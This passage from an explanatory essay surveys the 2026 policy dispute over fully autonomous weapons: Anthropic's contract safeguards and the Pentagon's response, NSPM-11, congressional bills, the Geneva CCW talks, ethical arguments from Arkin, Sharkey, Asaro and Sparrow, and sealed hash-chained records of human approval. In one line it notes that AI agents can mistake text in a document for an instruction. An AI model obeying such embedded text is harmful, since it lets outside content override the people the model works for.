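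| Falling rounds and debris won't cause excessive harm | Calculated impact areas and counts of people nearby | Only partly, because "excessive" is a judgement |

A commander who accepted this case would know where the gun could fire and how to stop it, but would have much less evidence about how often it would choose the wrong object. The approval should therefore specify this base and software version, and lapse when the software changes or a new season brings different birds. Someone would also have to take responsibility for the claims marked "no", either by restricting the gun's use or by accepting the risk in writing.

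## The 2026 dispute over fully autonomous weapons

An assurance case shows which claims about a weapon lack evidence, but someone must decide how much missing evidence is acceptable. During 2026 the American government, one of its AI suppliers, Congress and the United Nations argued about this in public. Most of them used "fully autonomous" for a weapon that chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. They disagreed about whether such weapons work well enough, and whether they would be acceptable even if they did.

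### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied its language models to the Pentagon's classified networks, and American forces used them in operations against Iran. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

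According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, Anthropic holds that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better models could make the first claim false, but their effect on the second depends on the reason for it, since someone might want humans to decide even if machines made fewer mistakes.

The reliability claim fits what researchers know about AI agents, which can give different answers to the same problem and mistake text in a document for an instruction. But reliability depends on the task. A drone in its last seconds of flight would more likely use a small recognition network than a large language model. A language model would be more useful for choosing targets or directing other software. In the accounts by Bloomberg and Liang, neither side names a task, an error rate or a test that would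 settle the question.

The Pentagon's best argument is that military policy should be set by an elected government acting within the law, with commanders answering for the results. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use has a veto that voters never gave it, and could use that veto during a war. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, reflects this view and tells agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. It also orders them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

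However, the authority to use a model doesn't make it reliable, and its maker may know best where it fails. "Any lawful use" is also a weak safeguard against unreliable software, because the law of armed conflict sets no maximum error rate. The more specific American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

### A new doctrine and a missing directive

The Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. A new chapter describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. It warns that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but this is a forecast and doesn't authorise fielding them. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which it doesn't provide. When Bloomberg asked about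 the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" but didn't say which decisions are critical.

The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. It doesn't specify what should change, but the update has to respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policies, which include both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and testing rigorously.

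The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. The Air Force's experimental target recognition program, for example, may have been reliable with its original sensor but clearly wasn't robust when the sensor changed. The memorandum sets no thresholds for either, but it orders standardised methods for testing AI in national security and a plan for an AI test range. These could affect reliability more than new wording in the directive.

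On 4 December, three months after the deadline for a revision, the 2023 directive was still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Withholding a revision would be a change for this policy, because the Department of Defense cleared the 2023 directive for public release.

Critics had worried that a quick revision would shorten testing. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) published six questions to Hegseth. One was how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. Another was whether enemies might provoke an accident with an autonomous weapon so that an allied country would stop letting American forces use its bases. Ordinary accident testing would probably miss that danger because the enemy would choose the conditions.

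### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He argued that war now changes too fast for the Pentagon's procedures (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach its first operational capability by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

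The new command is only a plan for now, and accounts differ on what Congress would have to approve. Vincent writes that a command of this type requires a statute. The National Law Review says the president can create it under existing law. It adds that the Senate would have to confirm the commander and that the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

"Autonomous" in the new command's name covers drones and robots in general, many of which people still steer, so the name doesn't imply that weapons will choose their own targets. The command could, however, affect who tests them. A Senate proposal for a similar command would give it authority over operational testing. A specialist command could collect test data from every service, which would help with the shortage of trials, but it would also judge whether weapons were ready while having a mission to field them quickly. The Pentagon's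 budget request would cut funding for its independent test office by two-thirds, according to Liang, after Hegseth had already halved the staff.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these results. But the division that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

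### Safeguards in Congress

Several members of Congress want to write limits into law so that the Pentagon couldn't change them on its own. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026) describes the AI Guardrails Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a House bill followed in July. The proposals with the best chance of becoming law are in the annual defence authorisation bill, which each chamber has drafted separately.

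| Proposal | Main requirement | Last reported step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Guardrails Act | A human authorises any killing by an autonomous weapon | Introduced in the Senate, 17 March |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | A human makes the final decision on lethal force | Introduced in the House, 17 July |
| Senate defence bill | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", plus supervision, records and testing | Blocked in the Senate, 14 July |
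| House defence bill | The Pentagon updates its directive | Passed the House, 22 July |

The first two would require a person to approve lethal attacks. The Senate defence bill wouldn't, although the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) suggests otherwise. The bill repeats the Pentagon's flexible phrase, and Liang reads the text as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons.

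Its technical requirements are more useful. Operators would need to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and a central collection of failures and near misses. Counts of near misses would supply some of the information that accident investigations leave out. The logic is harder to record, because a neural network's logged input, scores and software version don't amount to a reason that a person could check.

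The House committee's version is less detailed but in one respect covers more software. It would extend the Pentagon's rules to programs that recommend targets or plan attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The rules would then presumably cover Maven, which put the school in Minab on a list of recommended targets.

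None of this is law. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212. It didn't vote on an amendment by one of the July bill's sponsors against AI carrying out offensive lethal force by itself. The Senate hasn't taken up its own bill since July. Congress was still negotiating a final version on 28 November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*). Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if the negotiations fail, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, and Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the Senate text largely follows, is in line to chair the committee. His safeguards would then have a good chance of returning.

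### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons limits particular weapons, and its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. Its review conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted countries to draft binding rules within a year, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

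According to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that draws on several news reports, the conference's chair had proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol, while the United States had proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. The agreement, reached shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, kept the two-year timetable but replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate". Members are to elaborate an instrument by consensus by 2028, and it may carry no legal obligations.

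Nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia filibustered but that the American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept. The Guardian lists France and Germany among the countries resisting a binding law, but NPR lists them among those demanding a timetable for one. Ukraine relies on increasingly autonomous drones, but LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, says it supported or was willing to accept a binding protocol.

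Texas Public Radio reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the members now have a deadline for producing an instrument but haven't agreed that it will be binding.

### Speed and rivals

The case for full autonomy is clearest in defence. Suppose 100 attack drones reach a base within two minutes, and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one. One operator can check 12 of them, so the base needs nine operators working without pause. As drones get cheaper, the attacker can send more of them, and the defender must add people, let some drones through or allow software to fire without waiting. Jamming creates a similar problem for a force whose attack drones need a radio link to an operator. Requiring approval can also lead to deaths,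 because if waiting makes a force lose, the soldiers and civilians it protects will suffer.

This argument is strong for missiles and drones in flight, and American policy already allows supervised weapons that defend bases. It is weak for buildings, because they don't move. Another hour spent checking the school in Minab would probably have done little harm. A missile launcher that hides within minutes of firing is a harder case.

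The argument from rivals also assumes that their weapons work. If a rival's drones waste half their munitions on decoys, a country gains little by copying them. Each country's preparations give the other a reason to hurry, even if both would prefer to go slowly. An agreement could stop this race only if each country had some confidence that the other was keeping to it.

### Tested limits, or not yet

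A more cautious group would allow autonomous attacks wherever tests support them. They argue that reliability depends on the weapon and the conditions, so permission should too. An army could then use an interceptor that shoots down missiles over open water even though no software can reliably recognise a surrendering soldier. The weakness is that someone has to keep the limits up to date during a war. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge will be loosening restrictions promptly as AI improves. Tightening them when an enemy changes its camouflage may be at least as difficult, and it requires the monitoring that three of the ten surveyed officials couldn't promise.

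People who say the technology isn't ready would bar all fully autonomous weapons until someone shows that it is. They can point out that no public test shows software reliably telling lawful human targets from unlawful ones, and that a fault in widely used software would affect every weapon running it. But "the technology" includes both the decades-old Harpy and language models that nobody designed for weapons. A claim about readiness should name the weapon, where it would be used and the acceptable error rate, because otherwise no test result could show that the technology had become ready.

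### Arkin's argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known moral case for these weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that they could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, even if not perfectly. As evidence that soldiers often fall short, he cites an American military survey in Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

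A robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can hold fire until the target is identified with certainty. Arkin also expected machines to avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to fit new information to what one already expects, which may have misled the crew of USS Vincennes. A robot serving alongside soldiers might also report any crimes they commit.

Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", a program placed between the decision to fire and the weapon. It permits a shot only if the mission's rules call for one and none of the legal prohibitions in its memory applies. Arkin proposed that the first uses be narrow missions such as countering snipers, and he later supported a moratorium until machines could meet the standard.

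Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, replied in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that machines lack the perception and understanding of a situation needed to tell civilians from combatants. A governor may apply its rules perfectly and still allow an unlawful attack, because it relies on other software to identify civilians. The Vincennes case therefore supports Arkin only in part, since software doesn't panic but can still misclassify an aircraft, as Patriot's did with a British jet.

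The benefit of a machine's lack of emotion depends on how many of soldiers' wrongful attacks are caused by emotion. Suppose soldiers encounter 1,000 civilians and wrongly attack ten of them, four out of fear or anger and six because of misidentification. A machine without emotions would do better overall if it misidentified fewer than ten, even if it misidentified more than the soldiers' six. Nobody has measured what share of real wrongful attacks has each cause.

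Arkin's comparison with a frightened soldier also leaves out the operator of a remotely piloted drone, who isn't in danger either and can wait just as long before firing. Autonomy adds little to that advantage when the communications link works. Emotions can also restrain people, since some soldiers refuse unlawful orders out of pity or disgust. A designer could program a machine to refuse such orders, but may work for the government that gives them.

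### Objections that better accuracy wouldn't answer

The ICRC objects to some autonomous weapons even if they are accurate. It wants a ban on those that target people, and its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told Al Jazeera of a "fundamental ethical concern" about an algorithm deciding who lives. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued similarly in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that people have a duty not to give the authority to kill to a process without human judgement.

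The idea is that killing someone needs a justification, and that a person must have weighed the reasons for it. Software can reach the right answer by calculating a score, without weighing reasons in this sense. Many people would similarly object to a court that passed death sentences by computer, even if it convicted fewer innocent people than a jury.

The most serious reply is that if autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. It's unclear why the way the decision is made should matter more than those deaths. Existing weapons don't always involve a judgement about each person either. An artillery crew fires at coordinates and may never see whom the shell kills. Asaro's side can answer that a person still decided to attack that place at that time, but a person who sends an autonomous drone to a small area for ten minutes has decided something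 similar.

The ICRC distinguishes between weapons that target people and weapons that target objects, but a weapon that attacks only tanks still endangers the three or four people usually inside each one. The distinction makes practical sense on grounds of reliability, because software can recognise tanks more easily than combatants. But if the objection is that no algorithm should decide who dies, it seems to apply to the crew as well.

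Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for war crimes. If an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, he wrote, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine. The Senate defence bill would assign "ultimate human responsibility" to commanders and operators. A law can assign responsibility, but whether it is fair to punish a commander for an error that testing gave no reason to expect is a moral question. Punishing commanders after an error also doesn't give them the control they would have needed to prevent it.

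| Claim | Could evidence settle it? |
| --- | --- |
| Forces that wait for human approval will lose to faster ones | Largely, through exercises that count wrong attacks as well as losses |
| Current models are too unreliable | Tests can measure the error rate, but people must choose the acceptable one |
| Machines would break the law less often than soldiers | Yes for clear cases, but disputed ones lack reliable labels |
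| Armies will respect tested limits in wartime | Partly, through records of waivers, updates and incidents |
| Someone must be fairly responsible for every killing | No |
| No machine should decide to kill a person, however accurate it is | No |

People often support a moral claim with an empirical one, and then it is hard to tell what would change their minds. One test is to ask whether they would accept a machine shown to make half as many mistakes as any soldier. Someone who says yes is objecting to poor reliability.

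### Why treaty verification is hard

Treaties are easiest to verify when inspectors can count large objects, such as missile silos. A drone that attacks without human approval may look exactly like one that waits for it, because the difference can be a single setting. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Anduril's Altius may be one of these weapons.

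Even an inspector who could read the software would learn only what was on the drone that day. The owner could install another version the same night and remove it before the next visit. The number of drones also makes verification harder. If inspectors examined 300 randomly chosen drones from the nearly two million that Ukraine built in 2024 and found no forbidden software, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of about 1% on the share of violations, or about 20,000 drones.

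The wording of a treaty affects what inspectors would look for. A ban on autonomous attacks would require evidence of how an army used each drone. Banning the capability instead would remove the need for that evidence, but much of the capability has legitimate uses. A drone that waits for a person's approval may already find, classify and follow targets, and could attack autonomously if it were allowed to proceed without that approval. Banning those functions would also ban many weapons with a human in the loop.

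Physical evidence such as wreckage can expose some violations but can rarely prove compliance. If a drone has no antenna, like the Russian ones in Zaporizhzhia, no person could have approved a target during the flight. But a drone with an antenna may still have attacked without human approval.

A treaty could be worthwhile even without inspections. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has none, and armies haven't come to rely on such weapons. Binding rules would also affect what law-abiding governments buy and how they train their officers. But the Biological Weapons Convention lacked inspections too, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast weapons programme after joining it. Countries that keep to an unverified ban on autonomous weapons would run the risk that a rival is secretly building them.

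### Sealed records of human decisions

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A treaty body would check records showing that people had controlled particular attacks, instead of inspecting drones. The army would keep the records secret but seal them so that it couldn't alter them later without detection.

In a simple version, the operator's console saves the image on the screen, the time and the operator's approval. It then calculates a fingerprint of the record,

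*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *record*ₙ),

where *h*ₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the previous record. H is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one character of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same one. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before, deleting or altering an old record would change every fingerprint after it.

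The army sends only the fingerprints to the treaty body, which can't work out the images from them. After a disputed attack, the treaty body asks for the record and recalculates its fingerprint. If it matches the one the army sent, the army hasn't changed the record since then. The method also works when the drone explodes, because the record is on the ground.

A match doesn't prove that the original record was true. A government that owns the console could have a program press the approve button, or could run unrecorded drones and deny that they were its own. Special hardware might confirm that a person was present, but the government would also have access to that hardware. Rivals could infer something about the pace of operations from the number of fingerprints alone, unless the army added dummy records. For last-mile drones, the record would show what the operator marked but not what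 the drone hit after the link failed.

An approval also does not prove that anyone exercised judgement, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds still produces a valid record. But the record would include how long the officer took, and thousands of records would show how often officers rejected names.

Sealed records are therefore much better for defending an honest army against a false accusation than for catching a determined cheat. They may be most useful inside a country, where auditors with security clearance could compare their contents with investigations of what the weapons hit. The records of target selection in the Senate defence bill could serve this purpose if an office outside the chain of command held the fingerprints. This arrangement would still have to pass Congress, but it wouldn't require Russia's consent.
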